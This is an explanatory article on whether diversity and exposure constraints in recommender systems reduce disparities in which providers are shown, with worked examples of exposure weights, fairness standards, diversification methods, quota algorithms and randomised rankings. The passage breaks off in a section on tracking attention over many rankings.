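# Diversity and Exposure Constraints in Recommender Systems: Do They Reduce Disparities in Who Is Shown?

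## What is a disparity in exposure, and when is it unfair?

A recommender system is software that chooses which few items from a large catalogue to show each person. The items may be songs on a streaming service, posts in a feed, candidates on a recruiting site or loan requests on a lending site. Each item has a provider, the person or organisation that gains when people see it, such as an artist, seller, creator, borrower or job candidate. Recommenders often show some groups of providers far less than others. One remedy is to add a rule to the system. A diversity constraint makes the items in a list differ from one another in an attribute such as genre or skin tone. An exposure constraint limits how unevenly the system divides attention among groups or providers. Companies and researchers have tried both, but it is still unclear how far such rules narrow the gaps, what users lose and how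 long the gains last.

A more varied list does not always divide attention more evenly, and neither change guarantees more listeners, sales or job interviews for the people shown, so each of the three needs its own evidence.

### From the catalogue to the screen

Large recommenders usually work in stages, because a precise model cannot score a huge catalogue quickly enough. Google's *Recommendation systems overview* describes a common three-stage design. The first stage, candidate generation or retrieval, selects a small part of the catalogue; on YouTube it reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. A slower, more precise model then gives each remaining item a relevance score, an estimate of how well it suits the user or the query, and ranks the items by that score. Finally, re-ranking reorders the list to apply further rules, such as removing items the user disliked, favouring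 fresh content, or keeping the list diverse or fair. Some companies use more stages. *UniRec* (2026) reports that the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou uses six, going from 8,000 videos to 3,000, 500, 100, 10 and finally 6.

Generative recommenders, which use a language model to write a code for the item the user is likely to want next, have not replaced this design. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) finds that such models mostly serve as the retrieval stage and pass a hundred to more than a thousand candidates to a separate ranker. Kuaishou's OneRec can replace the whole chain. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), it matched the existing system in a week-long test on 5 percent of traffic, but it did better when a second model chose among its outputs.

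The stages matter because re-ranking cannot bring back an item that retrieval drops, so that item gets no attention. Chen and colleagues studied a common training step that improves the first ten results. On one dataset of office products, 22 percent of the items that users chose next and that the earlier model had ranked in its top 500 fell out of the top 500 after that step. A check of only the top of the list would have shown an improvement and missed this loss.

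### Why a lower place means less attention

People tend to read a list from the top down. *RecGaze* (2025) cites click logs and earlier eye-tracking studies that confirm this for search results and recommendations. It also introduces an eye-tracking dataset in which 87 people chose films from pages laid out like a streaming service, with ten rows each. Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis (2026) analysed this dataset in *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence*. Participants looked at the first film of the top row on 2,157 of 2,375 screens, but at the first film of the sixth row on only 1,363. The experimenters randomised the order of the rows, so better films at the top do not explain the drop.

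Researchers usually turn this pattern into a number by giving each place in the list a weight:

exposure = 1 / log2(1 + rank)

First place has a weight of 1, second place 0.63, third place 0.50 and sixth place 0.36. These weights come from discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a score for ranking quality that counts relevant items more when they are near the top. Dividing DCG by its best possible value gives NDCG, the version most studies use.

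The curve is a convention, and attention on real screens departs from it. In the films experiment, the sixth row got 63 percent as many looks as the top row, whereas the formula would give sixth place 36 percent. In the top row, attention did not fall steadily from left to right but dipped after the first film and rose again towards the right edge of the screen. Other researchers leave rank out altogether, and this choice can determine whether a gap exists. *Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines an item's exposure as the number of users whose list contains it, so first place and tenth place count equally.

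### Six candidates for one job

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, imagine a recruiting site that shows employers six applicants for a software engineering job. The site sorts the applicants by score, and a score of 0.80 means that 80 percent of the employers who run this search would find the applicant relevant.

| Rank | Applicant | Relevance score | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
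| 1 | Man | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Man | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Man | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Woman | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Woman | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Woman | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The men average 0.71 in exposure and the women 0.39. A gap of 0.03 in relevance becomes a gap of 0.32 in exposure, and women on average get 45 percent less exposure than men. (Singh and Joachims write 30 percent, but their own formula gives 45.) This happens because exposure here depends only on the order of the scores, not on the distances between them. If the women had scored 0.10 instead of about 0.76, their exposure would be the same. But adding 0.06 to each woman's score would swap the two averages.

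This list serves the employer well. It follows the Probability Ranking Principle, an old rule of information retrieval under which designers sort results by probability of relevance. Singh and Joachims show that this order is the most useful to the user whenever attention falls with rank. But here the employer would lose very little from a more even split. When Singh and Joachims equalised the two groups' average exposure, using scores almost identical to those above, DCG fell from 3.8193 to 3.8031, or about 0.4 percent.

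No single order of the six can produce that even split. The group that holds first place averages at least 0.58, even if its other two members take the last two places, which leaves the other group with at most 0.52. The site therefore has to alternate between several orders over many searches. An applicant's exposure is then an average, calculated by multiplying each rank's weight by the applicant's probability of getting that rank and adding the results. Singh and Joachims find the best mix of orders with a linear programme, a standard optimisation method.

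### Which standard?

An exposure disparity is a gap between the share of exposure a group or provider gets and the share it should get under a stated standard. In the table above, the women receive 35.5 percent of the exposure. Whether that is too little depends on the standard. Suppose, for example, that women make up 40 percent of the site's members but 30 percent of those who meet this job's requirements.

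| Standard | Women's target share | Verdict on 35.5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure among the six shown | 50 percent | 14.5 points too little |
| Share of the catalogue (all members) | 40 percent | 4.5 points too little |
| Share of the qualified pool | 30 percent | 5.5 points too much |
| In proportion to relevance | 49 percent | 13.5 points too little |

The first three rows are one rule applied to three pools. Everyone in the pool gets the same average exposure, so a group's share of attention matches its share of the pool. Zhao and colleagues state that equal average exposure for two groups is the same as total exposure in proportion to group size. People who favour different rows disagree about who belongs in the pool.

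Equal exposure among those shown does not require anyone to trust the relevance scores, but it also ignores differences in relevance. When Singh and Joachims lower the women's scores to 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the rule still produces the same mix of rankings, in which roughly every second place goes to someone hardly any employer wants. Catalogue share also ignores relevance, and a record label could raise its target by uploading more tracks. The qualified pool deals with the relevance problem by admitting only people who meet the requirements, but there can still be disagreement over who wrote the requirements and whether the job needs them.

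Sometimes the natural pool for comparison is outside the system. In another of Singh and Joachims's examples, someone who searches for pictures of a "CEO" may expect the results to show men and women in roughly the proportions in which they run companies.

Under a different standard, exposure should be proportional to relevance. The women's scores average 0.76 and the men's 0.79, so a woman should get about 96 percent of a man's exposure, but she gets 55 percent. This standard can justify unequal exposure when users prefer some items to others. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, 2026) gives the example of a film service that spreads exposure evenly between blockbusters and niche films, and so recommends niche films to people who do not want them.

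It can also reverse which group is treated unfairly. If the women's scores are 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, their proportional share is 2.5 percent, so the same 35.5 percent of exposure is far too much and the men get too little. No reordering of the six could fix this, because the bottom three places alone carry 35.5 percent of the exposure.

The relevance standard does not correct for bias in the scores. Singh and Joachims say in a footnote that the women's disadvantage of 0.03 could come from 3 percent of employers being biased against women. Making exposure proportional to such scores would build those employers' bias into the target.

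A designer might also care more about clicks than glances. If a click requires both that the employer notices an applicant and that the applicant is relevant, expected clicks come to about 0.56 per man and 0.30 per woman. Singh and Joachims also offer a constraint on expected clicks. This click model may still be too simple, because position seems to affect what people choose even after they have looked. Among films in the second column of the page, Kang and colleagues found that users clicked on 74 of the 1,880 they looked at in the top row and 16 of the 1,226 they looked at in the sixth.

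Whether a disparity is unfair depends on which standard is right for the setting, and somebody has to argue for that standard because it can't be calculated. Singh and Joachims think that books in a library have no strong claim against a reader who wants to find one of them, but that job candidates do have a claim. Researchers often skip this argument. Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in Recommender Systems*, reviewed more than 160 publications and found that most did not make clear what moral claim they were addressing or who was making it. Discrimination in hiring is publicly debated, but Deldjoo and colleagues saw no sign of such a debate about the questions many papers address, such as whether it is fair to recommend niche films.

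### Groups, individuals and users

All the standards so far compare group averages, which can look fine while individuals do badly. Individual fairness means that similar people get similar treatment. In the example, the first of the three men gets twice the exposure of the third, though their scores differ by only 0.02. Singh and Joachims note that their relevance constraint removes the disparity between the two groups but not this drop-off within a group. Their framework can treat each person as a group of one, but then somebody must decide who counts as similar to whom. Rampisela finds that most measures of individual fairness don't depend on that decision and instead record how much everyone differs from everyone else.

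The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, is one of these measures. For n providers with exposures x1 to xn, it adds up the absolute differences between all pairs, counting each pair in both directions, and divides by 2n times the total exposure. It is 0 when everyone gets the same and approaches 1 when one provider gets everything. For the six applicants it comes to 0.20. The coefficient takes no account of relevance, so a high value shows concentration, and whether the concentration is unfair depends again on the standard. (It has technical flaws as well.)

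Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *Stairway to Fairness*, show how much group and individual results can differ. They had four language models recommend films, jobs and musical artists, and measured how evenly recommendation quality, measured by NDCG, was spread across users. With one model and the film data, the Gini coefficient was 0.130 between groups defined by gender, age and occupation, which looks quite even, but 0.705 between individual users.

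That experiment concerns fairness to users, who can complain that the system serves them worse than it serves others. Providers can instead complain that the system hides them. A constraint that helps providers may leave users as well off as before or make some of them much worse off, so fairness to each group needs its own measurement. On some sites the same person is both a user and a provider. A job seeker, for example, is a user when the site recommends vacancies and a provider when it recommends candidates to employers.

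### Where the gaps come from

The example of the six applicants shows that large disparities in exposure can arise without biased data. Accurate scores 0.01 apart are enough if one group happens to score just above the other and the system always sorts by score.

Popularity is another source of disparity, and a very large one in music. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, took a public version of a model that the streaming service Deezer has used to extend playlists, trained it on Spotify playlists and counted whose songs it recommended. Ten percent of the artists received 80 percent of the recommendations, and the Gini coefficient was 0.87. This was an experiment, so exposure on either live service may differ.

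Part of the concentration was already in the playlists, where close to half of the tracks appeared only once. The model increased it by recommending common songs about 1.8 times as often as their frequency in the playlists would predict, while never recommending many rare songs. This increase is popularity bias, the tendency to recommend already popular items more than users' tastes warrant.

*Bridging Semantic Understanding and Popularity Bias with LLMs* (2026) names several causes of popularity bias. Systems have little data on unpopular items. Collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar users liked, favours items with many interactions, and so do training objectives that reward overall accuracy. The resulting exposure can make popular items even more popular. A system can produce disparities by gender or race in this way without knowing anyone's gender or race. *Aligning Recommendations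 with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) lists the chronic under-representation of female artists as one of the inequalities that popularity bias reinforces.

Unfairness can also come from the data. Deldjoo and colleagues list skewed sampling and past discrimination among its sources, along with business goals that a company builds in on purpose, such as promoting whatever earns it the most. Deleting a protected attribute, such as gender or race, from the data does not solve the problem, because other information can act as a proxy for it. A home address can reveal race, and school grades partly reflect family income. Usage logs record only what people chose, and standard tests count an item without a rating or a click as irrelevant, even though the user may never have seen it. A provider whom the system has rarely shown therefore has little chance to earn a good score, and under a standard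 based on relevance, that low score may then justify low exposure.

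## Does a more varied list make exposure fairer?

When a system sorts by relevance alone, a provider with a slightly lower score repeatedly ranks below its competitors. A designer can reduce the influence of the scores by also rewarding variety. The idea comes from search, where it was meant to help users by keeping near-identical results from filling a page. Whether it also helps providers depends mainly on which kind of variety the rule rewards.

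### Two ways to diversify a list

Maximal marginal relevance builds a list one item at a time. At each step it adds the item with the highest value of

λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity

Here similarity is how close an item is to its nearest match already on the list, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance between relevance and similarity. At λ = 1, only relevance counts.

Suppose a listener's best match is song A, with a relevance of 0.90. Song B has a relevance of 0.85 but sounds much like A (similarity 0.9). Song C has a relevance of 0.70 but sounds different (similarity 0.2). With λ = 0.7, B scores 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.325 and C scores 0.43, so C ranks second. With λ = 0.9, B scores 0.675 and C scores 0.61, so B ranks second. The two scores are equal when λ is about 0.82.

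A determinantal point process judges whole sets of items. Yin, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Diversity in Session-Based Recommendation*, describe its essential property: sets whose items differ from one another get a higher probability. To calculate that probability, the designer fills a square table with numbers. Each item's squared quality, q², goes on the diagonal, and the two qualities multiplied by the similarity s go in the cell where two items meet. The probability of a set is proportional to the determinant of its part of the table. For two items the determinant is

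q1² × q2² − (q1 × q2 × s)² = q1² q2² (1 − s²)

If we use relevance as quality, A and B get 0.81 × 0.7225 × 0.19 = 0.111. A and C get 0.81 × 0.49 × 0.96 = 0.381, so this pair is 3.4 times as likely despite C's lower relevance. The determinant depends only on quality when s is 0 and falls to 0 when s is 1, so two items with s = 1 can never appear together.

For longer lists, the determinant in a determinantal point process reflects all the similarities in the set, whereas maximal marginal relevance uses only each new item's similarity to its closest match among those already chosen. Checking every possible set would take too long, so recommenders usually add items one by one, as they do with maximal marginal relevance. Pinterest has used a determinantal point process to vary the skin tones in its results.

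Providers appear in neither formula unless the designer defines similarity by something about them.

### Alternating genres and alternating groups

A recommender might rank six songs, three by men and three by women. The highest-scoring rock song and the highest-scoring jazz song are both by men. A designer who finds too much rock near the top could alternate genres, or alternate men and women instead.

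| Rank | By relevance | Alternating genres | Alternating men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock, man (0.90) | Rock, man (0.90) | Rock, man (0.90) |
| 2 | Rock, man (0.88) | Jazz, man (0.86) | Rock, woman (0.84) |
| 3 | Jazz, man (0.86) | Rock, man (0.88) | Rock, man (0.88) |
| 4 | Rock, woman (0.84) | Jazz, woman (0.82) | Jazz, woman (0.82) |
| 5 | Jazz, woman (0.82) | Rock, woman (0.84) | Jazz, man (0.86) |
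| 6 | Jazz, woman (0.80) | Jazz, woman (0.80) | Jazz, woman (0.80) |
| Average exposure, men | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Average exposure, women | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

Alternating genres makes the list more varied but doesn't increase women's exposure, because the rule takes the best song of each genre, then the second best, and men are ahead in both. Alternating men and women cuts the exposure gap from 0.32 to 0.16. A gap remains because a man still comes first every time. If a woman came first in half of the searches, both groups would have an average exposure of 0.55.

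Using gender as the similarity measure in the two formulas works less well than alternating. Suppose similarity is 1 for two artists of the same gender and 0 otherwise. Under maximal marginal relevance, once the list holds one man and one woman, every remaining song is equally similar to something on it. The penalty is then the same for all of them, so relevance alone determines the rest of the list. With λ = 0.9, the gap for these six songs is 0.19. A determinantal point process does even worse, because any three songs include two by artists of the same gender, so every set of three has a determinant of 0. A designer needs a graded measure of similarity or a rule that counts the places each group has had.

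### When variety narrows the gap

Diversifying by genre can still help a group whose members work mostly in neglected genres, but it can also hurt. If a list ranks a rock song first, a woman's rock song second and a man's jazz song third, alternating genres swaps the last two and moves the woman down. The choice of categories also matters. Yin and colleagues found that how varied a system's lists look depends partly on how finely the catalogue is divided.

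Even a rule that diversifies by group makes exposure fairer only if it has the right target. Yin and colleagues give the example of a pool of job applicants that is 10 percent women. A diversity objective aims for equal numbers of women and men in the results, while statistical parity, which matches the results to the pool, calls for 10 percent women. If there are 100 applicants and the ten women share half of the exposure, each woman gets on average nine times as much as each man. Measured against the pool, that is a new disparity in favor of women. Some diversifiers avoid this by aiming for proportions instead of equal numbers. PM-2, for example, gives each category the same share of the results as it has in a longer list of candidates.

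Re-ranking also can't meet a target without enough eligible items. If the retrieval stage returns 100 songs and three are by women, re-ranking can put at most three songs by women in the top ten. That raises women's average exposure, but the gain goes to at most three artists.

Finally, a list can include equal numbers from each group without giving the groups equal exposure. The women among the six job applicants had half of the places but only 35.5 percent of the exposure, and a check that only counted women and men would miss that gap.

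Zhao and colleagues are more optimistic and call greater item diversity an effective way to promote fairness between items. Yin and colleagues explain one way this can work. Systems often widen the range of what they recommend across all users by showing more long-tail items, the many that few people choose, which gives those items a fairer chance. But the range across all users can grow or shrink independently of the variety in any one person's list.

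### One person's list and everybody's lists

List diversity is how varied the items shown to one user are. Aggregate diversity is how widely the recommendations to all users spread over the catalogue. A system that gives everyone the same ten songs from ten genres has high list diversity, but those ten songs get all the exposure. A system that plays each listener a single, different artist has low list diversity and high aggregate diversity. Providers as a whole depend on aggregate diversity for exposure.

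In a large experiment at Spotify, the two moved in opposite directions in what people played. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, studied 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, a shelf near the top of the app's home screen showed each user ten podcasts. A neural network picked the podcasts for 405,401 randomly assigned users, based mainly on their music listening. The other 447,536 saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of their own gender, age group and country.

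The personal picks raised podcast plays per user by 29 percent but made each listener's plays less varied. Holtz and colleagues measured variety with entropy, which is 0 when all of a person's plays fall in one category and rises as they spread over more. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5 percent lower with the personal shelf. The shelf also changed who listened at all, so that comparison is not quite fair, but the estimated drop was almost the same, at 11.3 percent, for people who would have listened either way.

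Although each user's listening became narrower, plays spread somewhat more evenly across podcasts. Among the 1,000 most-played, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.692 to 0.642. Listeners also differed more from one another, with a measure of the distance between each person's mix of categories and the average mix rising by 6 percent. The differences between the two groups shrank quickly after the experiment, when they no longer saw different shelves.

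Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, found that recommendations concentrated sales at a large North American retailer. The two-week experiment ran on the retailer's Canadian website in August 2013, with 1.1 million visitors and more than 82,000 products. About a tenth of the visitors saw a panel of products that other viewers of the same item had also viewed. About another tenth saw a panel of products that its buyers had also bought. The rest saw no panel.

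Both panels concentrated views and purchases on fewer of the shop's subcategories. With the panel based on purchases, the top subcategory's share of sales rose from 2.2 to 5.6 percent, and the top five's share rose from 10.0 to 14.5 percent. The variety in individual shoppers' baskets did not change consistently, perhaps because most buyers bought only one item in the two weeks. For films, though, individual purchases became more varied while total sales became more concentrated, because buyers who saw the panel combined genres more often but moved towards the same ones. Comedy, the most popular genre among these buyers, had a market share 11 percentage points higher than that of action, the most popular genre among visitors without a panel.

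Niche products still sold more with the panels than without them, but popular products gained more, so the niche products' share fell. A small seller who needs to cover costs might welcome this result, while one competing for attention might not. A measure of exposure disparity reflects only the loss of share.

Holtz and colleagues suggest that the contrast with the retailer may come from the algorithm, the setting or how diversity was measured. Measurement can't be the whole explanation, because concentration at Spotify also fell on the Gini coefficient. The comparison groups probably matter more. Spotify's comparison group saw bestseller lists, which concentrate attention so heavily that almost any personal list would spread it more widely, while the retailer's comparison group saw no recommendations.

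Both experiments compared ordinary recommenders with something other than a diversity constraint. They recorded what people played, viewed or bought, not how the system divided recommendation slots among providers. They are good evidence that variety for each person and a wide spread across the catalogue don't always go together, but not of how a diversity rule would affect either.

### Tests of diversification as a fairness method

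The Fair Ranking Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) provided a more direct test. It asked research teams to rank papers for real queries from the academic search engine Semantic Scholar. The rankings had to be useful and give groups of authors fair exposure across repeats of the same query. The teams did not know how the organisers would group the authors.

One entry treated this as a diversification problem. Its designers guessed which characteristics might matter and diversified the results by them. They tried authors' experience (estimated from citations), the number of papers from each journal or conference, and the papers' topics. They combined these with maximal marginal relevance, PM-2 and xQuAD, which gives extra credit to papers from groups that the list has covered little so far.

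On the 2019 and 2020 data, xQuAD raised the fairness of exposure by up to 50 percent compared with a ranking by relevance alone. Fairness here meant exposure in proportion to relevance. In the 2019 contest, a version of xQuAD was the fairest submitted system under both groupings the organisers used. Diversifying by topic looked especially promising, even though a topic is not a characteristic of an author. This is probably because a few well-known authors dominate the popular topics, so papers on other topics bring in other people. In the six-song example, by contrast, the same group was ahead in every genre.

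This is encouraging for systems that have no data on protected attributes, but the 50 percent improvement is the best result among several combinations, and because it is relative, a large gap could remain. The exposure was also calculated from a formula for attention, without observing any readers.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *FairDiverse*, offer a much broader comparison. Their open-source toolkit puts 28 fairness and diversity algorithms into one framework, so that researchers can test them under the same conditions. In one benchmark, nine methods re-ranked recommendations of computer games from the Steam store, and Xu and colleagues measured how the top ten places were divided among game categories. Five of the nine show the range:

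| Method | Gini coefficient (lower is more even) | Entropy (higher is more varied) | Ranking quality, original = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| min-regularizer | 0.137 | 5.38 | 0.927 |
| Welf | 0.264 | 5.23 | 0.967 |
| FairSync | 0.395 | 4.92 | 0.982 |
| CP-Fair | 0.442 | 4.84 | 0.998 |
| FairRec+ | 0.525 | 4.51 | 0.977 |

The Gini coefficient and entropy put all nine methods in the same order, largely because both measure how evenly places are divided among game categories. Their agreement is therefore little evidence that diversity and fairness go together. The orders could differ if entropy covered categories and the Gini coefficient covered game studios, as in the example with genres and gender. The comparison also leaves out the original ranking, so it shows which methods divide places most evenly but not how much any of them narrowed the gaps.

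The toolkit's search benchmark includes diversification methods, but scores them only on how well they cover the different meanings of a query. xQuAD came last of six on this benchmark, with 0.284 on a standard measure for the top ten results, against 0.368 for PM-2 and 0.445 for the best method. Yet xQuAD did best on fairness in the academic search tests. This suggests that a designer shouldn't pick a fairness method by its diversity score, though the evidence is weak because the data and inputs differ.

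### Airbnb's case for choice

In *Learning To Rank Diversely At Airbnb*, Haldar, Abdool and colleagues (2022) write that fairness constraints and a good choice for users are different goals that "lead to different paths". The rental site had ranked homes by their probability of being booked. Haldar and colleagues estimate that about 80 percent of guests lean towards affordable homes and 20 percent towards quality. Because the model applied the majority preference at each position, the whole first page was filled with homes that the 80 percent prefer.

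The new system resembles maximal marginal relevance. It takes a home's booking score and subtracts a penalty for its similarity to each home higher on the page. Similarity to the first home gets full weight, similarity to the second gets a third of that weight, and similarity to the third gets a ninth. A neural network learns to measure similarity from searches in which the guest passed over the first home and booked one further down.

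In an A/B test, bookings rose by 0.29 percent and their total value by 0.8 percent. Prices among the top eight results varied 3.4 percent more. Earlier attempts to diversify by fixed categories such as price, location or amenities had mostly failed, because a home could move up for being in the right price bracket even if it was worse in other ways that guests cared about.

Haldar and colleagues object that a fairness constraint gives up bookings now for later benefits that are hard to measure, so the company has to choose the balance without evidence. Their own method adds variety only where it should increase bookings. They accept that it can't serve every goal. If a company is willing to sacrifice something for gender equality among job applicants, for example, they recommend a fairness constraint instead.

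They are right that the goals differ, but the designs can be similar. Airbnb's formula and the academic search entry both start from relevance and adjust for what is already on the list. The two differ mainly in the source of their categories or similarities, which is guests' behaviour at Airbnb and was guesses about authors in academic search. The goals conflict only where fairer exposure reduces bookings, and that reduction can be small. In the example of the six job applicants, giving men and women equal exposure lowered ranking quality by 0.4 percent. Yin and colleagues found that accuracy and diversity sometimes rise together, depending on the model and the data.

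The objection about faith applies only if fairness has to benefit the company eventually, and a job candidate's claim to be seen doesn't depend on that. Focusing on bookings also involves guesswork about the long run, because a two-sided market needs hosts too, and a short test of bookings is weak evidence of whether hosts who rarely appear will stay.

A method that learns from guests' choices can reproduce their prejudices, just as relevance scores can reflect those of employers. If some guests avoid hosts of a particular race, the booking score and the learned similarity may both carry that bias into the ranking, and total bookings could still rise. To find the gap in exposure, Airbnb would have to compare the exposure each group of hosts receives with a target share, which its diversity method does not have.

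## How is a limit on exposure disparity built into a ranking?

After choosing a target share, a designer must decide how strictly to enforce it and over how many lists. The strictest rules set a minimum number of places that a group must hold by each position in every list. Others require fair exposure only on average, across a random mix of lists or in a running total for each provider. The loosest rules combine the relevance scores with a reward for even exposure, which a very relevant item can still outweigh.

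### Minimum numbers at every rank

Quota methods check every prefix of the list: the first place, the first two, the first three and so on. Otherwise, a system could meet a rule requiring four women in the top ten by putting them in the last four places.

*FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) uses a statistical test to set the minimum number of protected-group members in each prefix, meaning the top places down to a given rank. The test treats each place as the toss of a weighted coin, with the target share as the chance that the place goes to the group. A prefix fails if the probability of the group getting so few places is below a chosen cut-off. With a target share of 40 percent and a cut-off of 10 percent, four places without anyone from the group pass, because the probability of that is 0.6⁴, or 13 percent. Five fail, because the probability drops to 7.8 percent. The group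 therefore needs its first member by rank 5, a second by rank 9 and a third by rank 12.

The algorithm puts the protected group and everyone else in separate queues, each sorted by score. At each rank, it takes the highest-scoring person left in the protected queue if the minimum requires one, and otherwise the highest-scoring person left in either queue.

Zehlike and colleagues illustrate the test with searches from January 2017 on XING, a job site whose users are mostly in German-speaking countries. The top ten results for "copywriter" and for "economist" each included one woman. The copywriter was at rank 7, so her list fails the test at rank 5. The economist was at rank 1, so her list fails only at rank 9. By the usual formula for exposure, the economist gets 22 percent of her list's exposure and the copywriter gets 7 percent of hers.

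Because the test is repeated at many prefixes, a list that really did come from the coin would fail at least one check more than 10 percent of the time. Zehlike and colleagues therefore calculate a lower cut-off to use at each prefix. For a 40 percent target, it is 2.2 percent in a list of 100 and 1.0 percent in a list of 1,000. The algorithm provably meets all the resulting minimums if each group has at least as many candidates as the list has places. Among the lists that meet them and keep each group in order of score, the algorithm's list also minimizes the largest loss that any person suffers by ranking below someone less qualified.

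But the minimums are lenient. With a 40 percent target, the top ten needs only two members of the group, and the lower cut-offs can reduce that number further. The list of six job applicants passes even at a 50 percent target, despite its large gap in exposure, because the test doesn't require a woman until rank 4. The test checks each list separately and rejects only shortfalls too large to attribute to chance, so a small shortfall can recur in every list and pass each time.

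LinkedIn's search for recruiters uses tighter limits, with a minimum and a maximum for each group at every position in the list. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, multiply a group's target share by the position number, then round down to get the minimum number of candidates from that group so far and round up to get the maximum. Their DetGreedy algorithm fills the list from the top. If any groups are below their minimum, it takes the highest-scoring candidate from those groups. Otherwise, it takes the highest-scoring candidate from the groups still below their maximum.

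Suppose a search finds six men and four women, the target share for women is 40 percent, and every man scores higher than every woman.

| Rank | Women's minimum | Women placed so far | Next pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Man |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | Man |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Woman |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Man |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | Woman |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | Man |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | Man |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | Woman |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | Man |
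| 10 | 4 | 3 | Woman |

The women get 40 percent of the places but only 33 percent of the exposure, because each of them appears at the last rank the rule allows. Ranking by score alone would have given them 27 percent. If every woman scored higher than every man, DetGreedy would place the women at ranks 1, 3, 6 and 8, and they would get 48 percent of the exposure. The same quota can produce different amounts of exposure, and a group gets less when its members score lower.

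DetGreedy can also fail to meet its minimums when there are four or more groups. Take four groups with target shares of 40, 40, 10 and 10 percent, and suppose the two small groups have the best candidates. No group has a minimum above zero at ranks 1 and 2, so one candidate from each small group takes those places. At rank 3 the minimum for both large groups rises to one, but only one place is available, so one of them misses its minimum.

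This can't happen with three groups. After two places, the two large groups in the example are each 0.8 of a place short of their exact shares, so the other groups must be a total of 1.6 places over theirs. The maximum keeps each group less than one place over its share, so a surplus of 1.6 is possible with two other groups but not with one. Geyik and colleagues use this reasoning to prove the result for up to three groups.

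Another algorithm, DetConstSort, works for any number of groups. It counts up through the ranks until some group's minimum rises, then puts that group's best remaining candidate in the next empty place. It moves the candidate up past lower-scoring ones, as long as nobody drops below the last rank at which their group still meets its minimum. In simulations with up to ten groups, DetConstSort always met the minimums. DetGreedy missed them more often as the number of groups grew, but kept the lists closer to the order of the scores. LinkedIn chose DetGreedy, which is simple and safe for an attribute with at most three values. The share of searches that met the minimums for gender then rose from 33 to 95 percent.

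Researchers are still extending quotas to harder problems, such as merging several rankings of the same candidates, for example from different interviewers, into a single fair one. *Fairness in Aggregation* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm that finds the best fair top of the merged list. For a ranking of all the candidates, it guarantees that disagreement with the original rankings is at most twice the minimum, down from three times for the best earlier algorithm.

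### A random mix of rankings

Quotas leave a gap in exposure. The linear programme of Singh and Joachims closes it by mixing several rankings. For each item and rank, the programme sets the probability that the item appears at that rank. These probabilities form a doubly stochastic matrix, a square table in which every row and column adds up to 1, because each ranking matches items to ranks one to one.

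With two applicants, A and B, the whole table depends on one number, x, the probability that A comes first.

| | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|
| A | x | 1 − x |
| B | 1 − x | x |

First place has an exposure of 1 and second place 0.63, so

A's exposure = x + 0.63 × (1 − x) = 0.63 + 0.37x

B's exposure = (1 − x) + 0.63x = 1 − 0.37x

If A's relevance is 0.8 and B's is 0.6, the list's average usefulness to employers is 0.8 times A's exposure plus 0.6 times B's, or about 1.105 + 0.074x. Without a constraint, the best choice is x = 1, which always puts A first and gives 1.178.

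Each constraint adds an equation that x must satisfy. For equal exposure, A's exposure, 0.63 + 0.37x, must equal B's, 1 − 0.37x, so x is 0.5 and usefulness falls by 3.1 percent. For exposure in proportion to relevance, A's exposure divided by B's must equal 0.8/0.6, so x is about 0.82 and usefulness falls by 1.2 percent.

With more items the programme has more unknowns, but the constraints are still simple sums of the probabilities, so standard software can find the best solution. The site can then turn the probabilities into actual lists, because any doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted mix of fixed orders (the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem). Here the mix is 82 percent "A, B" and 18 percent "B, A". A mix for n items needs at most (n − 1)² + 1 orders, which is 26 for the six job applicants. Singh and Joachims needed only two to equalise the groups' exposure and three to make it proportional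 to relevance. For each search, the site draws one order at random according to the weights. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the draw to the user's identity, so that the results don't change when someone repeats a search.

This method guarantees the most useful mix of rankings that satisfies the constraint, provided that the relevance scores are right. But it is fair only on average. An employer who searches once and hires from that list sees only one ranking, which still puts one candidate first.

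Some constraints also have no solution. Even if A always comes first, A gets at most 1.58 times B's exposure. If B's relevance were 0.4, A would deserve twice B's exposure, which is impossible with only two places. Singh and Joachims point out that adding items from neither group widens the range of possible ratios. Adding an irrelevant third item would allow the order A, filler, B, which satisfies the rule exactly by giving A an exposure of 1 and B 0.5. But A gains no exposure, B loses some, and the employer sees a worse list. A designer who sets a proportional constraint should check that the ranking doesn't meet it by pushing people down.

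Speed is another obstacle. A search with 1,000 candidates has a million unknown probabilities, and Geyik and colleagues judged that solving for them would be too slow for a live system.

### Keeping accounts over many lists

A system can also avoid random draws by tracking how much attention each person has received. *Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) requires that each person's total attention over a series of rankings be proportional to their total relevance. If someone ranks too low in one ranking, the system can make up for it by placing them higher in a later one.

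The system keeps two totals for each person, the attention received so far and the attention deserved so far. Both are shares of the whole, so in each ranking they add up to 1 across everyone. When a new search arrives, the system chooses the order that brings the two totals closest together:

unfairness = sum over all people of |attention received − attention deserved|

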